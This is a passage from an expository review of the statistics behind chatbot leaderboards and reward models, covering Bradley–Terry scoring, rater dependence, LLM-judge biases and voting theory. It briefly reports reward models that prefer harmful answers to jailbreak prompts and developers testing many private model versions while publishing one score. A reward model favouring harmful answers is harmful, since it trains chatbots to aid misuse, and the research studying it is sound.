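Giving each pair of models equal total weight makes the scores noisier. Suppose three equally strong models have 10,000 votes between A and B but only 100 for each of the other two pairs. The standard error of the A–B gap is 3.5 Elo-scaled points without weighting and 16.5 with it, because the 200 votes involving C then have a large influence on the gap between A and B. If the Bradley–Terry formula is true, both versions converge to the same scores, so weighting adds noise without any benefit. The benefit comes when the formula is false, because the weighted scores no longer depend on the site's sampling rule.

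Weighting also makes some votes more influential. In the same example, each vote involving C has 100 times the weight of a vote between A and B, so dropping one has a much larger effect than it would without weighting. Huang and colleagues used an unweighted fit in their audits of Chatbot Arena. On a weighted leaderboard, the most influential votes might be those on rarely compared pairs.

### Do real models form cycles?

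The audits of real leaderboards described earlier measured how easily neighboring models swap places, but not how often models form cycles. Counting the cycles in a table of wins would not show how common true cycles are, because many would be due to chance. If three models are equally good, the majorities between them have a one in four chance of forming a cycle.

A strong cycle would be easy to distinguish from chance, but confirming a weak one takes a lot of data. The early Chatbot Arena dataset had about 200 votes per pair on average. With 200 decisive votes, a majority is statistically distinguishable from chance only if it is larger than about 57%. Confirming a cycle of 51% majorities would take nearly 10,000 decisive votes on each of its three pairs.

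Khalaf and colleagues' method looks for a model, or a random mix of models, that no rival beats on average. In the pooled Arena data, it selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so no rival can have had a majority against Gemini. This provides some indirect evidence about cycles, because it means there was none at the very top of that dataset, although models lower down could still have formed one.

The ranking can depend on how often each pair of models is compared even when there is no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The gap between the observed win shares and the fitted probabilities is therefore a better measure of the risk than the presence of cycles. A site could refit its scores under several plausible sampling schemes and report which models change places.

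### How the mix of prompts changes the result

Prompt frequencies affect rankings in a different way from pair frequencies. A pair's overall win share is an average over prompts:

fᵢⱼ = Σ Q(z) fᵢⱼ(z), summed over prompts z,

where Q(z) is the share of prompts of kind z. Changing Q changes fᵢⱼ itself, so the true scores can change even if the Bradley–Terry formula is correct for every kind of prompt. The reasoning is the same as for groups of raters: if X wins on coding and Y wins on everything else, some share of coding prompts will make them tie.

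*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.6% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena asked for SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose that X beats Y in 80% of votes on SQL and 50% of votes on everything else. X then wins 50.18% of all votes, which gives it a lead of just over one Elo-scaled point. On a leaderboard of only SQL prompts, X would lead by 241 points.

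The simplest remedy is a separate ranking for SQL. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable one needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes. SQL makes up 0.6% of prompts, so the site would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. A narrower category would need even more.

They instead train a language model to predict a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt. They replace its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a score for each of 130 models, and train it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For a prompt z,

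P(i beats j on z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ(z) − θⱼ(z))).

To rank models for any chosen mix of prompts, such as a company's past queries, they

1. predict the scores for each prompt in the mix;
2. convert them to win probabilities and average these over the mix;
3. fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to the averages.

Averaging a model's scores across kinds of prompts can give a different order from fitting all the votes together. Suppose X leads Y by 600 points on 30% of prompts and trails by 200 on the other 70%. X's average lead is 40 points. But X has a 97% chance of winning on the first kind of prompt and a 24% chance on the second, or 46% overall. Y therefore wins more votes and leads by 29 points in the combined fit.

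The averaged probabilities usually don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so step 3 also requires choosing a pair distribution. The result is only as accurate as the predicted scores, which may be inaccurate if the model was trained on few similar prompts.

Two results provide good evidence that these predictions are useful. On 41,507 votes held out from training, adding prompt information to a single leaderboard improved predictions several times as much as that leaderboard improved on guessing. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues also entered a system on Chatbot Arena that sent each prompt to the model with the best predicted result. It took first place, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. Such a system can beat the best single model only if other models do better on some prompts and the system can often predict which model will do better.

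It is less clear how much a realistic change in prompts would alter the ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language, about 10% of the total vote count. Some models rose by up to 15 places.

That is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary change in the site's users, because Fleisig and colleagues chose the best language separately for each model and allowed any language with at least 20 votes. Twenty votes provide very little information about 55 models, so a model may do best in a language partly by luck. Reaching 10,000 votes from 20 would mean copying each vote 500 times. Choosing the language using half of the votes and measuring the rise using the other half would give a fairer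 estimate.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranks ten models on about 140,000 Arena votes and finds that the order varies across ten categories of prompt. But many confidence intervals are wide, and many apparent differences between models are not statistically meaningful.

Mixing prompts can also create cycles. Suppose that a third of prompts rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. If adjacent models are 100 points apart in each ranking, A beats B overall, B beats C and C beats A, but each wins only 50.7% of the vote. Doubling the number of votes between A and B would then put A about 2 points ahead of B. For each model to win 60% of the vote instead, adjacent models would have to be nearly 370 points apart. Mixing prompts is therefore likely to create only weak cycles unless the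 models' relative strengths differ enormously from one kind of prompt to another.

### From ranking models to scoring responses

A reward model applies the same formula to single responses. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))),

where a neural network computes the score r. The result of Pukdee and colleagues still holds, but the average is now over prompts and pairs of responses. If the network can't reproduce all the preferences, the responses that raters compare most often have the most influence on its scores.

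The comparisons are also much sparser. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, while a model on Arena may appear in thousands. No chain of votes links responses to different prompts, so the network can score new responses only through features they share with responses in the training data.

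The choice of training comparisons therefore affects what a reward model learns. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. In the table, connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. Margin is the typical size of the learned score differences.

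| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mostly safety) | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasize safety have low connectivity to the test and the lowest accuracy. This fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because it matches the test.

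### When raters disagree for reasons the reward model can't see

Most reward models receive the prompt and the response but no information about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input. It proves that a reward model that can assign any scores, trained on unlimited votes on uniformly random pairs, learns scores that rank the alternatives by Borda count. The reason is the same as for leaderboards with equal sampling, except that each fᵢⱼ is now an average over the hidden context.

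They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and whose users mostly have high incomes. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, has a value of 10 units for the 20% of users who need it and −1 unit for everyone else, who find it annoying. (These numbers are invented.) The average benefit is 1.2 units, but 80% of users vote for a response without the information. The reward model learns to score such responses higher, because a vote records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly.

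Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda order still matches the ranking by average benefit in some cases, such as when raters differ only by random noise with the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because one response matters far more to some users than to others.

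The proof assumes that pairs are chosen uniformly at random, but in practice they come from responses a chatbot generated. If the training data contain many comparisons between some kinds of response and few between others, the learned order can differ from the Borda order, as it can on a leaderboard.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied one kind of hidden context in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Raters chose the more helpful response in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers.

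| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two because it has to give each response the same score whichever question the rater was answering. A different mix of the two kinds of vote would probably shift it towards one or the other.

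The proposed remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters, and a developer can then rank responses by the low end of their distributions. With one version of the method, ranking this way reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The two sets of instructions made the disagreement in this dataset unusually sharp, so the method may detect less when raters simply have different tastes.

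### Why near-unanimous votes make predictions unstable

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds between two responses follow from their odds against another one:

odds(i over j) = odds(i over k) × odds(k over j).

Odds change quickly when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If a model wins 99 of 100 votes against another, its odds are 99 to 1, but if it wins 98, they are 49 to 1. That one vote changes the estimated gap between the models by about 120 Elo-scaled points, whereas going from 50 wins to 51 changes it by only about 7.

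Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how this affects pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose that raters prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time. The formula then gives i a 67% chance of beating j. If training shifts the first probability by 1% in either direction, to 98.01% or 99.99%, the prediction becomes 50% or 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the higher figure, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

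Direct comparisons between i and j would limit the error, and a leaderboard site can collect them. Reward models are less protected from this error because they must score many responses that no rater has compared. Xu and Kankanhalli demonstrate the instability mathematically rather than in trained reward models. In practice, training methods that discourage extreme scores should reduce it.

### When the responses are too similar

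Raters can express a preference through their votes only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. If every answer to someone in mourning is secular, raters who would have preferred a religious one can't show it, and reweighting their votes won't recover that preference.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. One was a standard answer from a Llama model, and the researchers had prepared the other three to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned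 towards secular values and individual self-expression. They estimate that these answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

That figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis excluded every case where a participant chose the standard Llama answer. The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the models' answers, and GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time on responses with known labels.

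This lack of variety carries over to preference datasets, whose candidate responses usually come from independent runs of one or more models. On average, only 15% of sets of four such responses included one that expressed traditional values. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 60% by asking a model to write four responses together that represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Reward and training methods learned people's differing values better from one model's responses sampled this way than from 21 models' ordinary responses.

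Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this technique, contains 233,319 comparisons by raters in the five countries. Its response pairs deliberately contrast values, so their distribution differs from that of an ordinary chatbot's responses. A reward model trained on it should learn more about conflicts of values but may need other data to distinguish between answers that differ mainly in accuracy or clarity.

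## What happens when votes are not independent?

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of votes is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states the theorem for a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct option, and the voters judge independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, a majority of 10,001 about 98%, and a majority of 100,001 almost always.

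The theorem requires a correct option. A request for a program can have one, since the program either runs or fails, but many prompts, such as a request for a birthday poem, do not. A survey of this literature, also titled *Jury theorems*, describes the goal as finding the truth rather than representing people's preferences fairly.

Even when votes only express taste, independence matters because the usual standard errors assume it. They shrink with the square root of the number of votes only if each vote adds new information. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes that results are independent when a different person makes each comparison, but probably not when one person makes several.

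### Many votes from one rater

Suppose that each rater casts m votes on whether model A is better than model B. Let σ² be the variance of one vote and r the correlation between two votes by the same rater. The sum of a rater's votes has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²,

which is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance of m independent votes. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of votes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would give the same precision.

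The correlation r reflects how much raters differ. If raters' chances of preferring A have mean p and standard deviation s, then r = s²/(p(1 − p)). When p is 50%, a correlation of 0.1 means that s is about 16 percentage points, so a typical rater's chance of preferring A is between 34% and 66%.

If 500 raters cast 20 votes each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 10,000 votes carry about as much information as 3,450 independent ones. The standard error of the gap between two models of similar strength rises from 3.5 Elo-scaled points to 5.9. A 9-point lead would then be 1.5 standard errors instead of 2.6, and would no longer look statistically clear.

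Recruiting new raters helps much more than asking the same ones for more votes:

| Raters | Votes per rater | Total votes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 3,450 |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 4,780 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,260 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

However often they vote, 500 raters can never be worth more than 500/r, or 5,000 independent votes.

On Chatbot Arena, a small group casts a large share of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes the site's public log up to August 2024, which has 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers. The average identifier cast fewer than four votes, but the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions never changed, or roughly 60 or 70 votes each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so colleagues in one office may share one,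 and a person with a phone and a laptop may have two.

The simple formula can overstate the problem on such a site, because a person's votes usually concern many different pairs of models. The effect on the gap between A and B depends on whether a rater's votes shift it in the same direction. If only one of a rater's 20 votes involves A or B, the other 19 have little influence on the gap. But if a rater always prefers longer answers, that habit helps the same wordy models across many pairings.

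### Unequal weights

Unequal weights also reduce precision, even when the votes are independent. The weighted average of independent votes has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)², so the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

In the earlier post-stratification example, this formula turns 1,000 votes with weights of 0.43 and 2.33 into about 570.

When raters cast different numbers of votes, the most precise weighting lies between counting every vote equally and counting every rater equally. Suppose that 100 heavy users cast 91 votes each and 900 people cast one vote each, again with r = 0.1. Under either scheme, the 10,000 votes give only about as much precision as 1,100 independent votes, because the first relies too much on the heavy users and the second discards most of the information in their votes.

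The most precise weighting scheme gives each rater a total weight of m/(1 + (m − 1)r). A heavy user then counts 9.1 times as much as someone with one vote, and the effective sample size rises to 1,810. But if heavy users have different tastes from everyone else, the weights also change whose preferences the ranking represents.

### Resampling whole raters

Arena's original bootstrap drew individual votes at random, which treats them as independent. A cluster bootstrap instead draws raters at random and includes all of each rater's votes.

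If a few heavy users determine a model's rank, that rank will change whenever resampling leaves those users out or includes them twice. The method also accounts for votes spread across many pairs, because it keeps each person's votes together, so the influences of those votes can add up or cancel.

The same approach works for votes that share a prompt. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by the research proposals they write. Its 1,200 comparisons form 200 groups of six, and the comparisons within a group cover the same four proposals on the same literature. Resampling whole groups gave confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. The order of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the gaps between them were large enough that the extra uncertainty did not change the ranking.

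The correction can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that, on tests with several questions about the same passage, accounting for the grouping makes standard errors up to three times as large. A threefold increase means a design effect of nine. These tests score models on questions instead of ranking them by votes, but the statistical problem is the same.

Intervals that ignore shared prompts can also miss the true value too often. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated five LLM judges that all compared the same two answers to each prompt. Intervals that treated the judgements as independent contained the true win probability only 83% to 84% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Grouping the judgements by prompt raised this to about 95%.

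Testing for dependence among one rater's votes requires data that show which votes came from the same person. The French government's compar:IA release has no user identifiers, so *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) could not run this test. It resampled whole calendar weeks instead, and its main intervals widened only slightly. Resampling weeks accounts for events that affect everyone in a given week, but it is a poor substitute for resampling users, because a regular user's votes are spread over many weeks. A site can release random codes in place of names or addresses, but linking a person's prompts together makes that person easier to identify.

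### Habits that raters share

Resampling raters can't reveal a habit that nearly all of them have, because nearly every rater drawn has it too. The habit shifts the scores, but the confidence intervals stay narrow around the shifted scores.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why shared evidence undermines the jury theorem. Votes are independent in the sense the theorem requires only if the last thing that influences all of them is the truth itself. Jurors usually share a later influence, the evidence presented in court, and if that evidence is misleading, it misleads them all.

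Raters who read the same confident but wrong answer are in a similar position. Suppose that 70% of raters recognize the better answer on 80% of questions, but on the other 20%, 70% choose the worse answer because of an attractive error. A single rater is right 62% of the time. The majority vote of a large group is right on 80% of questions, whereas it would almost always be right if the raters' errors were independent. Adding raters makes the majority more certain to be wrong on the remaining 20%.

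Zilinskas and colleagues looked for preferences that voters shared in 137,113 decisive French votes on 116 models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 19% higher odds of winning, after accounting for the models involved and other formatting. When the analysis also included length and language, the increase for bold text fell to 11%, and each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8% higher odds. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

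These results don't show that the raters were wrong to prefer such answers. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can make it easier to use. If the habits were pure error, removing their effect should bring the ranking closer to tests of capability. For 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a change well within chance, and to 0.64 after adjusting for everything.

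Raters' habits can also change together over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose among returning voters, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole increase. Chen and colleagues attribute it to people expecting more as newer models improved. Allowing for events that affected all votes in the same week raised the standard error of this trend from 0.07 to 0.18.

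The comparisons between models were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, presumably because higher expectations apply to both answers. But the scores can still change if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model's share of decisive votes stays at 66.5%. If more "both are bad" votes reduce decisive votes from 70% to 56% of the total, its lead shrinks from 82 points to 65.

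### When language models cast the votes

A leaderboard with a single LLM judge has one rater, even if it has 50,000 votes. Resampling prompts shows how precisely those votes measure that judge's preferences. Resampling raters would draw the same judge every time and give an interval of zero width. The width would be zero only because the data contain no information about how another judge would vote.

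Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. In the main experiment, they had to decide for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one chosen most often by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With nine judges in place of m votes, the effective number of votes is

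9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

On a separate task, choosing the better of two responses, it was 2.0. The total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many judges of this kind a panel has.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best judge alone. Kohli estimates that the majority vote would have been right on about 94% of items if the judges had the same error rates but erred independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

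Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. If 55 of 100 people chose one label, a judge that chose another is not necessarily wrong. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed and found that disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer groups. But the judges could still share a defensible reading that most people rejected. The result is therefore better evidence that LLM judges resemble each other than that they are inaccurate.

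### Careless, inconsistent and coordinated votes

Some votes contain little or no judgement. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some of the labels in about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
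| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. But random votes shouldn't favor any model on average. If 10% of votes become coin tosses, every vote share moves a tenth of the way towards one half, so 60% becomes 59%. When all pairs have equal numbers of comparisons, this doesn't change the expected order. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks like chance among models with close scores. The experiment is therefore mainly further evidence that models in the middle of the ranking are closely spaced.

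Real careless votes may do more harm than random votes. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer adds only noise if the site assigns sides at random, but one who skims and picks the longer answer consistently favors models that write longer answers.

Careless votes are also hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate responses to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. The students still agreed very little, and on some criteria their agreement was worse than chance. A filter that removes raters who disagree with others would therefore remove many honest ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings implied by each person's votes, since people may agree on these even when they disagree about single answers. But this requires many votes per person, and the average voter in the public log cast fewer than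 four.

Another approach is to check whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this for PRISM, the 75-country dataset described earlier, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses reward models.) They found 683 cases where the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

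They also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. In that dataset, 36% of repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency because it includes pairs of prompts that differed in how harmful they were. For prompts with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. (The abstract wrongly presents this gap as the shift caused by filtering.) Filtering for consistency therefore also selects for stricter views. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. These were ratings of harm, so they don't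 show how much such a filter would change a ranking of models.

Coordinated voting is an extreme form of dependence because many votes reflect a single decision. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites work by Min and colleagues (2025) that suggests coordinated voting can artificially raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena.

### Weights learned from the votes

Some methods estimate how much each rater should count from the votes themselves. They give rater k a sensitivity γₖ and assume that

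P(rater k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A rater with high sensitivity nearly always prefers the model with the higher score, while one with a sensitivity of zero chooses at random. The fit estimates the sensitivities and the scores together. Each vote contributes γₖ(y − p) instead of y − p to the condition that determines the scores, so the sensitivity γₖ acts as a weight. Crowd-BT (2013) introduced a reliability estimate for each rater, and more recent methods do the same for LLM judges.

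This makes the reasoning partly circular. Raters gain weight by agreeing with the fitted ranking, and the ranking depends most on the raters with the most weight.

Liu and colleagues show how a fault that has nothing to do with judging quality can lower a judge's weight. Many LLM judges favor whichever answer comes first. Let D be the chance that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the chance that it picks the second. If the fit ignores this position bias, its estimate of the judge's sensitivity shrinks by a factor of about

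1 − D²

when the models are close in quality. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is only 36% of the true value.

The shrinkage happens because quality has little effect on the vote when a judge strongly prefers one position. A small difference in quality changes a win probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an unbiased judge and 0.09 for this one. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of the first position, but the averaged votes still respond only weakly to quality.

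A biased judge's votes contain less information, so they should count for less. In this example, each vote has 36% of the information of an unbiased judge's vote, but a fit that ignores position treats it as having only 0.36², or 13%. Such a fit also doesn't account for the rare votes for the second answer being much more informative than votes for the first.

OSCAR corrects this by estimating a position effect for each judge, along with effects for answer length and for models from the judge's own family. Liu and colleagues applied it to 65,208 existing judgements in four datasets. Adding position alone reduced the error in predicting new votes by 14% to 23%, which is strong evidence that the effect is real. In three of the four datasets, it also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. On MT-Bench, the fit without position ranked Claude-v1 first, while the corrected fit ranked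 GPT-4 first and put all six models in the same order as human votes. That agreement is weaker evidence, because the two fits differed only in the order of the top two models.

One judge picked whichever answer came first more than 99% of the time when it saw each pair in both orders. Its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction, so giving it almost no weight was reasonable.

Learned weights can also nearly eliminate the votes of people who just have different tastes. Suppose that 70% of votes come from a majority that prefers X to Y 55% of the time, and 30% from a minority that prefers Y to X 80% of the time. With equal weights, Y leads with 55.5% of the vote. If the two groups also disagree about most other models, the overall ranking follows the majority, and the minority's votes look random or worse. OSCAR and similar methods require sensitivities to be positive, so they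 would push the minority's sensitivities towards zero. X would then lead with about 55% of the weighted vote, although Y received most of the votes.

The weights alone can't distinguish such a minority from careless raters, but two checks can help. An analyst can split the low-weight raters in half at random and rank the models separately from each half's votes. The two rankings should be similar if the raters share tastes, but unrelated if they are careless. A site can also show raters the same two answers again with the sides swapped. Someone who keeps choosing the answer that the majority rejects has a stable preference.

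A changed vote when a rater sees the same two answers again is harder to interpret, because a careful rater who finds them equally good may also switch. Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes are useful evidence that the models perform similarly. Giving these votes less weight would widen the gaps between scores and make the models look more different than most raters find them.

Learned weights are easier to justify when the prompts have correct answers, since disagreement is then more likely to be error. Even so, weights can't remove errors that the raters share. Kohli tested weighting judges by accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

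## What happens when models are added, duplicated or withdrawn?

Adding a model to a leaderboard can reverse the order of two others, even if nobody changes their mind about either of them. Suppose that every pair of models gets the same number of votes. A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 67% of the time. A leads with an average win rate of 57.5%, ahead of B with 56%. The site then adds an exact copy of C, which does as well as C against A and B and wins half its votes against C itself:

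| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average without the copy | Average with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 60% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| B | 45% | – | 67% | 67% | 56.0% | 59.7% |
| C | 40% | 33% | – | 50% | 36.5% | 41.0% |

B now leads A, 59.7% to 58.3%. With equal sampling, Bradley–Terry scores give the same order as average win rates, so the Bradley–Terry ranking reverses too. A goes from about 7 Elo-scaled points ahead of B to about 7 points behind.

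The copy adds no information about A or B, but it changes how much each opponent counts. Without it, half of A's average comes from its contest with B and half from its contest with C. With it, two thirds comes from C and its copy. B's average shifts in the same way, which helps B because it is better than A at beating C. Adding the copy gives A, B and C exactly the scores they would have without it if every vote involving C had double weight. A and B tie when those votes have 1.43 times the normal weight. Adding a model therefore reweights the opponents, which is easy to overlook because every vote still has a weight of 1. Giving all pairs of models equal weight doesn't prevent this, because the copy adds new pairs.

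The reversal happens only because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit these votes. If it did, A's 55% against B and B's 67% against C would imply that A beats C 71% of the time instead of 60%, and adding the copy would not change the scores.

### Two kinds of independence

Two different principles share the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and the Bradley–Terry method assumes one of them and violates the other.

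In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed, as a description of how one person chooses, that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. The Bradley–Terry model builds this in, because it sets the odds that model i beats model j to e^(θᵢ − θⱼ), which depends only on the two models' scores, θᵢ and θⱼ.

The standard objection to Luce's principle is that it fails for near-copies. Suppose someone choosing between an answer in verse and an answer in prose picks each half the time, and then a second, nearly identical verse answer is added. Under Luce's principle, the odds between prose and the original verse answer stay even, so each of the three answers gets a third of the choices. But the person would probably still choose prose half the time and split the rest between the two verse answers. Arena avoids this problem by showing only two answers at once,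 but it matters for studies like PRISM, which showed up to four.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's version, from 1951, requires that the order of A and B in a collective ranking depend only on how voters rank those two against each other. A Bradley–Terry ranking doesn't meet this requirement, because every comparison affects every score. In the example without the copy, B would overtake A if its share against C rose from 67% to 71%, even though no vote between A and B had changed. Arrow's principle concerns changes in preferences over a fixed list, but adding a model to the list raises a closely related problem.

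If Luce's principle describes the raters exactly, violating Arrow's does no harm, because with enough votes the fitted order of any two models matches the majority preference between them, whichever other models are on the list.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that when two or more voters rank three or more alternatives, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule turns every possible combination of voters' rankings into a collective ranking without cycles.
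- If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on voters' preferences between those two.
- No single voter decides the collective ranking whatever the others prefer.

A Bradley–Terry leaderboard does not meet the third condition, which allows it to always produce a ranking. However, preference data only partly fit the theorem's setting, because no rater on Arena ranks all the models.

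This also weakens the condition about unanimous voters. Suppose that A wins every vote against B but only 40% against C and D, while B wins 95% against each of them. If every pair is sampled equally, B averages 63.3% and A averages 60%, so B ranks above A. That couldn't happen if the same people had ranked all four models, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A leaderboard with a single LLM judge fails the last condition by design.

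The theorem shows that no rule can handle all possible combinations of rankings, but not every dataset creates a conflict. Some sets of votes have no cycles, and ranking each pair by majority works for those.

Independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, is a less demanding requirement than Arrow's. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines candidates as clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Under the requirement, as the paper explains it, removing one clone must not change whether a candidate outside the group of clones wins, or whether the winner comes from the group. The Borda count and Bradley–Terry rankings fail this test, but some majority-based rules pass it.

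Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which every rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The raters fall into three groups (40%, 30% and 30%), and each group ranks the alternatives a, b and c in a different order. Averaged over all raters, a wins most often, but adding an exact copy of c makes b win most often. The formula fails here only because the data mix raters with different tastes, as data from a public site normally do.

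### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers also create near-copies of their own models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues report that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These figures are approximate because models can misidentify their makers. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

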